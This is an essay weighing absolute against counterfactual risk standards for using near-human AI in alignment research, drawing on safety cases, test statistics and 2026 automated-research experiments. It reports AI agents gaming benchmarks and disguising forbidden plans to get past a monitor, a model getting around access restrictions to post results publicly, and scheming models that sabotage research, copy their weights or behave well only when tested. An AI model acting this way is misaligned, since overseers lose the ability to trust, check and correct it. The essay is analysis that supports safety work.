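# Absolute and counterfactual safety standards for using near-human AI in alignment research

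## The decision and the two standards for making it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. AI developers now have systems that come close to a skilled human researcher at many of the tasks involved. Such near-human AI may be better than the researcher at some tasks and worse at others, but it is good enough that a developer can consider handing over part of the work. The developer would then be relying on near-human AI for research it needs because it cannot yet be confident that its AI systems, including this one, do what it intends.

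A research director, a safety committee or perhaps a regulator therefore has to decide whether the AI may do the research. Unaided research is slow and rival developers may not wait for it, but an AI with the wrong goals could do great damage from inside a research program. People who argue about this decision tend to judge it by one of two standards. An absolute bar permits using the AI only if the risk that this causes a catastrophe is below a fixed level, whatever others do. A counterfactual bar permits using the AI if doing so lowers the total risk of catastrophe. "Catastrophe" here means something on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control over AI.

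### Why developers want AI to do alignment research

The plan dates to March 2022, when Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, used his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose a "minimal viable product" for alignment. In business, the phrase means the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike meant an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. It does not have to be smarter than the best human experts. It also does not have to be aligned in every respect, because it can do research without acting in the outside world or accessing the open internet, and it can be useful without reporting everything it knows.

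Part of Leike's case was that alignment had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them, so a system of this kind would let a company turn computing power, and hence money, into alignment progress. He also thought it was easier to judge a research idea than to come up with one, so people could have an AI produce a hundred proposals and pick the best. Critics objected at the time that selecting proposals that look good to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Leike acknowledged a large drawback. An AI that can do alignment research may speed up the building of more powerful AI even more than it speeds up alignment, because most day-to-day alignment work resembles other machine-learning research. But he thought this automation was very likely coming anyway.

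By July 2023, OpenAI had a new team, Superalignment, working on this idea under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Leike discussed the team in an interview on episode *24* of the podcast AXRP (2023). The team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at roughly human level and then use it to work out, within four years, how to align AI far more capable than people.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restated the plan with a higher requirement. Leike had wanted a system that speeds up alignment research, while Carlsmith's "alignment MVP" is AI labor that safely does all the thinking involved in that research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence alone, they could also build the researcher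 first, and he expects that using its help would be quicker. If they could not, they may still be able to build the researcher and reach an aligned superintelligence with its help.

Speed matters because AI can also do the work of making AI more capable. If that work uses fast, plentiful AI labor while alignment still depends on what Carlsmith calls "slow, scarce humans", the humans will run out of time unless developers deliberately hold back. He wants them to hold back, because he thinks doing a great deal of automated alignment research during an explosion in AI capabilities is extremely dangerous, and he values extra time even if the automation works. But he thinks it unwise to count on a long global pause, on the problem being easy, or on powerful AI arriving late. A 2025 plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog similarly argues that developers cannot count on being able to wait, given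 competition and how useful the AI would be for safety research.

Carlsmith also considers the worry that this idea gives companies cover for dangerous development. He agrees that it could, but replies that a plan's merits are separate from its misuse. That seems right about the plan in general, but it is less helpful for judging a particular company's decision, because the company invoking the plan also gains from having the more powerful AI.

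The decision is whether to let an AI do alignment research, which is different from letting it take the research over. Carlsmith reserves "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play any meaningful part in keeping the research safe and good. Using an alignment MVP can fall well short of that, with people reviewing the work as it appears and stepping in when they see a problem.

In experiments, researchers have already set AI agents to work on alignment problems. More broadly, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research and development.

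### Why research use is risky when no customer touches the model

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, including for research, whether or not the company ever releases it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced systems will be used internally first. Alignment research by a near-human AI is internal deployment almost by definition, and the public may not know the model exists for much of the period that matters.

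An AI model can cause harm before it is released. This makes it different from a car, which carmakers can crash-test before sale because the main danger is to the buyer. METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, explains how such harm can happen in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and use them to do harm. Employees can misuse the model in secret. The AI may also pursue goals that nobody intended, in which case it might sabotage further research, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into supporting it.

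A company that stops using its model internally removes the dangers that come from using it, but not the danger of theft. METR points out that this danger lasts as long as the company possesses the weights and secures them poorly. Much of the theft risk therefore exists whether or not the model is used for research, so an estimate of the risk added by research use should not include all of it.

Using an AI for research gives it more access and influence. An AI that does alignment research helps build the tools people will use to check later AI systems, and perhaps the AI itself. If it is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden goal, it could sabotage that research or withhold good work it could do, as well as try to escape or manipulate staff. A company that unknowingly replaced some of its safety researchers with a scheming AI would weaken the team meant to catch it.

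The work can go badly even if the AI is not scheming. Carlsmith argues that if an AI games the measure of success while helping to build a new model, the training run fails and the developers start again, but if it does so while helping to show that a powerful system is safe, they may not get a second attempt.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. METR concluded that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). This finding is only that a minimal deployment was plausible, which is well short of a catastrophe. Still, it comes from outside the companies and concerns systems they were already using.

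OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and later restored it in limited form. IT Brief UK reports that in one episode OpenAI told the model to report the results of a machine-learning task only on the company's internal chat, but the model got around restrictions on outside access and posted them to a public code repository. The harm was slight, but both the instruction and the restrictions failed during a research task that involved no customers. A month later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

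### What each bar permits and forbids

The two bars are easiest to tell apart with some notation. Let *a* be the probability that the company's own use of its AI for research causes a catastrophe. Let *r* be the probability of catastrophe if the company does not use the AI this way, whether from a rival's system or from some later system that nobody has learned to align. Let *s* be the probability that such a catastrophe still happens if the company does use the AI and the use itself does no harm. (Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, calls *a* the action risk, and the part of *r* that comes from other developers the inaction risk.) With *t* as the fixed limit, the absolute bar permits the use when

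*a* < *t*

and the counterfactual bar permits it when

*a* + (1 − *a*)*s* < *r*.

The numbers in the examples below are invented, with *t* at 1%.

- The absolute bar permits a lab to put its AI on alignment experiments at a risk of 0.5%.
- The absolute bar forbids the same work at a risk of 3%, even if a more careless rival is about to do something worse.
- The counterfactual bar permits the work at 3% if it cuts the risk from everything else from 20% to 12%, since the total is then about 15%.
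- The counterfactual bar forbids the work at 0.5% if it would only cut the other risk from 2% to 1.8%, since the total then rises to about 2.3%.

The counterfactual standard can be stricter than the absolute one, as the last example shows, although people often think of it as the laxer of the two. It usually will be laxer in a race between developers. But if rivals are far behind, or have all agreed to stop, people may have time to do the research themselves, and the counterfactual standard can then forbid a use of AI that a fixed limit would allow.

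Rearranging the inequality shows that the counterfactual standard permits the use only when *a* is below (*r* − *s*)/(1 − *s*). For small probabilities, this is close to *r* − *s*, the amount by which the research lowers the risk from everything else. If the AI's research achieves nothing, *s* equals *r* and the standard permits no positive risk, however reckless the company's competitors are. A company that defends its decision by pointing to its competitors therefore also needs to estimate how much good the research will do.

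### Who has to show what

Nobody knows the numbers that both inequalities depend on, which raises a separate question of where the burden of proof lies while the risk is uncertain. The company may have to make a positive argument for safety before it uses the AI, or it may be free to use the AI as long as nobody has found evidence of danger. People often confuse this question with the choice of standard, which determines how much risk is acceptable.

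Either standard can be combined with either burden of proof. A positive argument usually takes the form of a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A company that uses a safety case to meet a counterfactual standard has to make an argument about total risk, not just the safety of its own AI.

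| | The lab needs a positive argument | The lab needs only to have found no evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute bar | It uses the AI once it can argue strongly that the risk is below the fixed level. Until then it leaves the research to people and weaker AI. | It tests the AI, and uses it unless some result points to a risk above the fixed level. |
| Counterfactual bar | It uses the AI once it can argue strongly that total risk is lower with the use, which means arguing about the AI, its rivals and the value of the research. Until then it holds back. | It uses the AI unless evidence turns up that the use is worse than holding back. |

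Much of the disagreement about near-human AI comes from people using different cells of this table without noticing. Suppose one person says that a company has not shown its AI to be safe, and another replies that a rival will soon build the same thing with less care. The complaint is about the burden of proof and the reply is about the acceptable level of risk, so both can be correct without addressing each other.

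The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin, as it is likely to be with near-human AI. In a scenario Anthropic sketched in a 2024 discussion of safety cases, a model has triggered evaluations for sabotage-related capabilities, so its developers cannot rule out that it could deliberately underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. They may have circumstantial evidence, or a prior belief, that the model is not strategically deceptive, but they can no longer simply argue that it is too weak to do harm. At this point, a lab would stop and look for a better argument if it required a positive case for safety, but would continue if it required only an absence of evidence of danger.

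How reckless it is to continue depends on how good the tests are. A scheming AI would try to leave no evidence, so a clean record from weak tests is weak evidence of safety. The plan on Anthropic's blog relies on a more hopeful hypothesis, that if an early system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. If that is true, a thorough search that finds nothing is a fairly good argument for safety, and the two columns of the table differ less. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 counts somewhat against relying on this hypothesis, because existing evaluations missed failures that were discovered only when the model was in use. However, that model was not hiding what it did, and people did notice. For now, the columns still seem to differ substantially.

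"Proof" here means a strong argument from evidence, as it does in a courtroom. The definition from Clymer and colleagues uses the word "unlikely", not "impossible", and Carlsmith expects any adequate safety case for an automated alignment researcher to combine many kinds of evidence into a judgment about risk. A few people do want mathematical certainty. On their reading, an absolute bar with a positive burden rules out any research use of today's systems, because nobody has a theorem that a large neural network will behave as intended in the world. By the same standard, a counterfactual bar could never be met, because it requires, among other things, a forecast of what rival companies will do.

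## What the AI would work on and how much it would help

"Alignment research" includes both training a small chatbot to flatter people less and designing the training of a company's next frontier model. Under either bar, a committee has to judge this work task by task. The action risk *a* depends partly on what the AI can access while it works, such as code, computing power, the internet and other models it may train. The benefit, roughly *r* − *s*, depends on how well the AI does the task and whether anyone can tell how well it did. Experiments from 2026 give some idea of which tasks current AI does well.

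### Research that people can check and research they cannot

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some research, including much capabilities research, people mainly check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or whether the mathematics is right. A lot of alignment research is like this, and he calls it empirical alignment research. The rest is conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". An example might be an argument about whether a training method would still work on an AI far more capable than any that exists. Carlsmith compares conceptual research to philosophy and futurism, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement or making clear progress.

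Carlsmith divides research by how people can check an idea, not by how hard the idea is to think of. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it is not conceptual research in his sense because people could test it with experiments and mathematics.

The line is less clear in practice, because experiments also rest on concepts. Suppose two methods of timing how quickly brain cells reabsorb a chemical signal give about 1 and 10 milliseconds, and both results are replicated. One method may be measuring something else, but somebody has to think of that explanation. Carlsmith answers that people can test the explanation once an AI suggests it. That works for the ideas an AI offers but helps less with the ones it misses. If an AI reviewer points out a gap in a paper, a person can usually confirm it, but if the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the person still does not know whether the paper is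 sound.

Carlsmith would automate empirical research first and use it to make conceptual research easier to judge. Automated researchers could test "scalable oversight", in which AI helps people evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. He is unsure how far this can go, and doubts that it could enable average crowdworkers to judge new work in string theory. Automated researchers could also study how an AI behaves on tasks people can check, to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. A scheming AI would defeat this method by behaving well only on the tasks people can check. Starting with empirical research makes sense, but its value depends partly on how much it helps with conceptual research.

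### Experiments on problems with a score

Researchers working with Anthropic have tested automated alignment research on problems where results are easiest to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, one at a time, in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

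For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the literature. Five research agents then worked in parallel and shared their results. In each round, an agent searched the web, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked methods that used benchmark data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored it. The rounds continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

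On each public benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five benchmarks. This mean drops to zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. The evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. They tested the best methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and with Petri, an automated tool that stages conversations designed to provoke bad behavior.

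The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to the larger models, and almost every Petri comparison showed less of the bad behavior.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

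Anthropic's most striking result is on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 20% is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. That smaller lead is still useful, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, compared with $150 for the researchers. These results are stronger evidence that AI can search many methods cheaply than that its ideas are better than people's. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea made little difference, though people had still chosen the failures and the benchmarks.

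Chen and colleagues also had a weaker AI help align its successor, which is closer to the job developers have in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing the score on this same audit, which covered only the ten failures. The result is promising for those failures but is only weak evidence of how well aligned the model was overall.

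In the main experiment, a monitor found 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts. Most often an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 cases became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Anthropic adds that Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its cheating in its written reasoning, and that future models may not.

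The study covers only failures that people already know how to measure. Its benchmarks and audits are proxies for how a model behaves in real use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They also acknowledge that researchers at leading labs might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

The paper's title came to reflect some of this. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* appeared in August 2026, and the later version dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. The original blog version described the judge of success as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", while the later text refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". People choose the benchmarks and can choose poor ones.

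An earlier experiment showed that a high score may not carry over to a company's own models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. But when the team tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, any gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

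Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the problem in this earlier experiment as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. Even so, the agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.

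*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported on a similar project, in which an agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with minimal human intervention.

### Research without a score

Opus 4.8, the model that did well on the ten failures, did badly when it had no benchmark to improve on. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agent had six days for each question, and the original authors then graded its papers as they would a conference submission.

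They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent's first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ideas, but it abandoned them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Its AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agent mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims when it should have started again. Both projects used less than half of their budget for AI use, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

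The agent reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with very little help. Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating, and the agent gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. It failed mainly because of poor judgment, which is a problem for alignment research even when the AI is honest.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software to run the agent produced much the same failures. The team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the results could soon change these findings.

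Together, the experiments suggest that the AI can already speed up work on failures that people know how to measure. But many of the failures that matter for either bar may be hard to measure. A scheming AI would try to pass any benchmark for scheming, and some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because work on them is safer to automate. They cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that flawed human judgment can let errors pass undetected on tasks that are harder to check.

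### What each task needs access to

The experiments also give a rough idea of what access different kinds of research need. The last row of this table is an extrapolation, because none of the experiments tested purely conceptual work.

| Task | How people check it | Access the AI needs | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a known failure in a small open model | Benchmarks, including one the AI never sees | Code, one GPU and permission to train the small model | The AI games the score, or the method fails elsewhere |
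| An open-ended experimental study | Experts read the finished work | A virtual machine, the open web and hundreds of GPU hours | People rely on a bad study, or the AI misuses its wider access |
| Aligning the company's next model | Automated audits of the model's behavior | Influence over that model's training | The AI passes on flaws or a hidden goal |
| Conceptual research | People think about the argument | Documents and little computing power | People act on a persuasive mistake |

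Permission to train other models probably changes the risk most. An agent training the company's next model can affect a system more capable than itself, whereas one training a two-billion-parameter model on a single GPU can ruin an experiment. In the trial with Sonnet 5, the agent could only create training data, not propose new training methods. Chen and colleagues imposed this limit to keep the work cheap and fast, but a developer could impose a similar limit for safety.

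Internet access is another risk. The computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that an automated scientist will need to browse the web and import outside software, which gives attackers a way in. The AI may need internet access less than this suggests. When Chen and colleagues removed it from a run on sycophancy, they detected no loss in performance, while removing the initial literature review lowered performance by nearly nine percentage points. Each result comes from a single run, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the results hold, a developer could give the AI a prepared library instead and lower *a* with almost no harm to the research.

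Limiting an AI's access does less to make conceptual research safe. An AI that only writes arguments needs no GPUs or control over training, but if it wrongly persuades people that a powerful model is safe, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake. Approval for work on benchmarks therefore should not automatically extend to conceptual research, even though conceptual research requires less access.

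### An AI capable enough to help may be too dangerous

So far the AI has been useful on narrow problems. Some people think an AI capable of solving the hard ones would already be too dangerous to use. Joe Rogero (2025), for example, argues in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* that AI systems cannot make meaningful progress on alignment until they are competent enough to cause a catastrophe. He says nobody knows how to give specific goals to any AI, weak or powerful. He suspects that if people understood minds well enough to align even a weak AI thoroughly, most of that understanding would carry over to superintelligence, and they would hardly need the weak AI's help.

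The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in the discussion that followed on the online forum LessWrong. He accepts that people would find it hard to align a vastly superhuman AI directly, but he thinks the first automated researchers need much less than complete agreement with human values. They have to avoid scheming and genuinely try to do what people intend, including on open-ended tasks that are hard to check. They could then work on aligning systems somewhat more capable than top human experts, without solving the problem for every future AI at once.

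Much of this disagreement is about what "solving alignment" means. The Anthropic experiments give Greenblatt limited support, since the AI made measurable progress on some alignment failures. They do not refute Rogero, who could say that none of this work addresses the hard part of alignment. The rejected papers also suggest that AI is still poor at the kind of research the hard part would need.

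Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people would also be able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts. If so, there is probably a period before a takeover when somebody has an AI capable of doing the research. He accepts that a large number of AIs with great political skill and modest scientific ability might instead be better at seizing power than at research, but he does not think this is the most likely case. Even if he is right, people still have to get the AI to do the research safely.

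People who agree that near-human AI could help may still disagree greatly about how much. In a related online discussion, one participant guessed that a huge amount of well-executed, fairly ordinary machine-learning research could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Another replied that a 90% reduction could not be right, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together and mistakes in controlling the AIs would add to the risk.

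Neither gave a detailed calculation, but the difference matters a great deal to the counterfactual bar. If *r* is 50% and *s* is 5%, the bar permits the research at any action risk below about 47%. If the research reduces the other risk only to 45%, the limit falls to about 9%. A company could therefore justify a very large risk with an optimistic guess about its own research, whereas a fixed limit does not depend on that guess.

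### Where the AI's labor would go

A capable and trustworthy AI researcher does little for alignment if the company assigns it to something else. One reason to expect this is that AI companies already employ many people who could work on alignment and assign most of them to capabilities. If a company would put most of its human-level AIs on alignment, it is unclear why it does not already put most of its human researchers there. The usual explanation is competition, and that pressure may be just as strong when the first company builds human-level AI if the second is only months behind.

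A company might answer that its current models are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when the danger is closer. The company may be sincere, but people would have to trust a promise that it will have strong commercial reasons to break.

Alignment may not need most of the labor. Suppose a company spends 5% of its research effort on alignment now and continues to spend 5% when AI does the work. Alignment research would then get more done as the AI improves, and may keep pace with capabilities research. It could even speed up more than capabilities research if the latter runs short of computing power first. A company can also write rules that give alignment a head start, as Anthropic has done by exempting safety work from its waiting period.

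This weakens the objection but does not remove it. A constant share is enough only if alignment is about as easy to speed up as capabilities, and there is reason to doubt that. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took half an hour of training. Harder failures may appear only when an AI works independently for days, and the researchers worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A company using the counterfactual bar should therefore estimate *s* from the labor it has committed to alignment, and count any acceleration of capabilities from the same AI against the benefit.

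### Whether there will be time for the research

Barak objects to a different part of the plan. In the plan's simplest form, a developer builds an expert AI researcher, uses it to solve alignment and only then deploys powerful AI widely. Barak doubts there will be time to solve alignment between building the researcher and wide deployment, because AI systems improve unevenly and many companies in many countries are building and deploying them at once. By the time one of these companies has a truly superhuman safety researcher, he expects AI to be in use throughout society, including in places where it could do great harm.

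He also doubts that an AI scientist will find a single brilliant idea that makes everything safe. He expects safety to depend on many layers of protection, some of which people have to build in advance. He compares this to computer security, where finding a software flaw is of little use without a way to deliver the fix. People can also be slow to act on what they know. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for verifying data, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

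Barak still thinks developers should use AI to help with safety research, and he expects it to make researchers much more productive. But he wants companies to devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing power to safety at all times, instead of planning to use the AI for safety first and for everything else later.

That seems a good reply to his own objection, at least for research that can proceed gradually. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study found better training methods without a pause in AI development, though more ambitious research may need one. Without a pause, a company should count only the benefits that will arrive in time to affect the systems people are using. A method that works in small models still has to work in a production model before it can make anyone safer.

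## Arguing that the AI is safe without reference to rivals

A company that accepts an absolute bar has to show that *a*, the probability that its own use of the AI causes a catastrophe, is below the limit *t*. Its argument can leave out its rivals and how much the AI's research will help. The claim about *a* is simpler than the one a counterfactual bar requires, but with near-human AI it may be just as hard to support.

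### Building a safety case

"The model is safe" is too vague to check. A useful claim specifies the model, the work it will do, what it can access, how long it will be used, and the risk the company is willing to run. For example, a company might claim that using a certain model for six months to fix known failures in small open models has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

The company then divides the claim into parts that it can support separately. It might argue that the model is probably not scheming, that a scheming model could probably not do great damage with the access it has, and that people would catch dangerous mistakes in the model's honest work. Suppose it puts the probability of scheming at 1%, the chance that a scheming model would get past the safeguards and cause a catastrophe at 20%, and the risk from honest mistakes at 0.05%. (These numbers are invented, like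 those in the later examples.) Then

*a* ≈ 1% × 20% + 0.05% = 0.25%

so the use passes at a limit of 1% and fails at a limit of 0.1%.

Each number needs evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Developers sometimes leave out the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety-engineering critique of AI safety cases, cites a published framework that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A model's failure to carry out an attack in a test supports that claim only if a model with the ability would have succeeded in the test.

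A safety case also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what is unacceptable. In safety engineering, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, regulators, users and developers decide how much residual risk they will tolerate. A "risk owner" then either accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. British regulators expect the owner to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

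Feakins and colleagues point out a difficulty in applying this to AI. Engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and the severity of an existential catastrophe looks infinite, so even a negligible probability seems intolerable. A fixed limit on probability avoids the problem, but setting one means deciding to tolerate some chance of catastrophe.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for numerical limits of this kind, which developers would have to show they meet before going ahead. David Dalrymple and colleagues go further in their 2024 proposal for "guaranteed safe AI", which calls for a mathematical model of the world, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will stay within them or bounds the probability that it will not. The guarantee depends on how accurate the model of the world is. Feakins and colleagues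 doubt that formal methods will work for large general-purpose neural networks, since people have long questioned how practical these methods are even for more modest software. For now, a company that wants to meet an absolute standard has to rely mainly on tests and judgment.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a company gives its AI *n* test tasks and nothing goes wrong. If the AI fails at a true rate *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, by setting this probability to 5%:

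(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A hundred clean trials only show that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean trials. If the AI fails once, the company needs about 47,000 trials in total.

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. At that rate, a group of agents that carries out 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once every ten days. That may be acceptable if a failure means cheating on a benchmark, but not if it means copying the model's weights to an outside computer. Nobody can run 30,000 trials of a catastrophe, so the company has to test for a lesser misbehavior and then argue how often it would lead to something worse.

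Even if the monitor in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had been perfectly reliable and had found no cheating in the agents' 1,601 attempts, the result would only have shown that the rate of cheating was below about 0.2%. The true limit would have been higher, because the agents shared their results and their attempts were therefore not fully independent.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the AI does not behave differently when tested. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming, and a scheming AI would behave perfectly in every test. An honest AI would also pass, so a clean record is equally likely either way. The probability of scheming would therefore still be 20% after 30,000 trials, or even 30 million.

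An AI may need only a small clue to recognize a test. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. Models can also notice subtler signs of who wrote a text, which a human reviewer would not think to check.

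### Several checks that share a mistake

A company would normally combine behavioral tests with other checks, such as examining the model's internal activity and reading its written reasoning. Suppose each of these three checks misses a scheming model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%).

But the checks may depend on the same assumption. For example, the researchers may have developed all three on small models deliberately trained to scheme, and assumed that a model that came to scheme by itself would look similar. If there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false, and all three checks fail when it is, together they miss a scheming model about 5% of the time. This is roughly fifty times the earlier figure, although each check alone can still have a 10% error rate.

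Suppose the company started with a 20% probability that the model was scheming, and that an honest model would always pass. After the model passes all three checks, the probability that it is scheming is

(20% × 0.1%) / (20% × 0.1% + 80%) ≈ 0.025%

if the errors are independent, and

(20% × 5%) / (20% × 5% + 80%) ≈ 1.2%

if they share the assumption. Putting these into the earlier safety case gives a total risk of about 0.06% with independent errors and 0.3% with the shared assumption. A company with a limit of 0.1% would approve the use in one case and forbid it in the other, on identical test results.

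Adding more checks that rest on the same assumption achieves almost nothing, because even ten of them would miss a scheming model about 5% of the time, when the assumption is false. One further check that does not need the assumption, and also misses 10% of scheming models, would cut the remaining probability of undetected scheming from 1.2% to about 0.12%. A company should therefore focus on finding the assumptions its checks share. However, the 5% is itself a guess, and researchers cannot estimate the probability that an assumption is false if they have not noticed they are making it.

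### When AI does the research behind the safety case

So far, people have designed the checks and judged the results. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, consider what happens as AI takes over this work. They describe AI development as a series of agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N works with human researchers on aligning Agent N+1. The research ends in an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, based on all the evidence. This can be a safety case, a risk report or one person's judgment. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

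The chain has to start with an agent that is not scheming. The hope is that each step in capability is small enough for the current agent to help align the next one. People do less of the research at each stage, and eventually agents write much of the safety assessment.

Even a small error rate adds up over such a chain. If each assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming agent, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten generations is about 18%. The errors may well not be independent, because an agent cleared by mistake would help to assess its successors. Bowkis and colleagues also note that if an agent will itself do alignment research, showing that it is not scheming is not enough. Assessors also have to estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the next agent.

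A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or the agents and people might fail to find a way to align the next system, though they would then know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that the plan could still go wrong, because honest agents could produce a convincing but false safety assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues start their argument from Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which do not. Carlsmith similarly sorts research by how people can check it. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they cannot define one precisely. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

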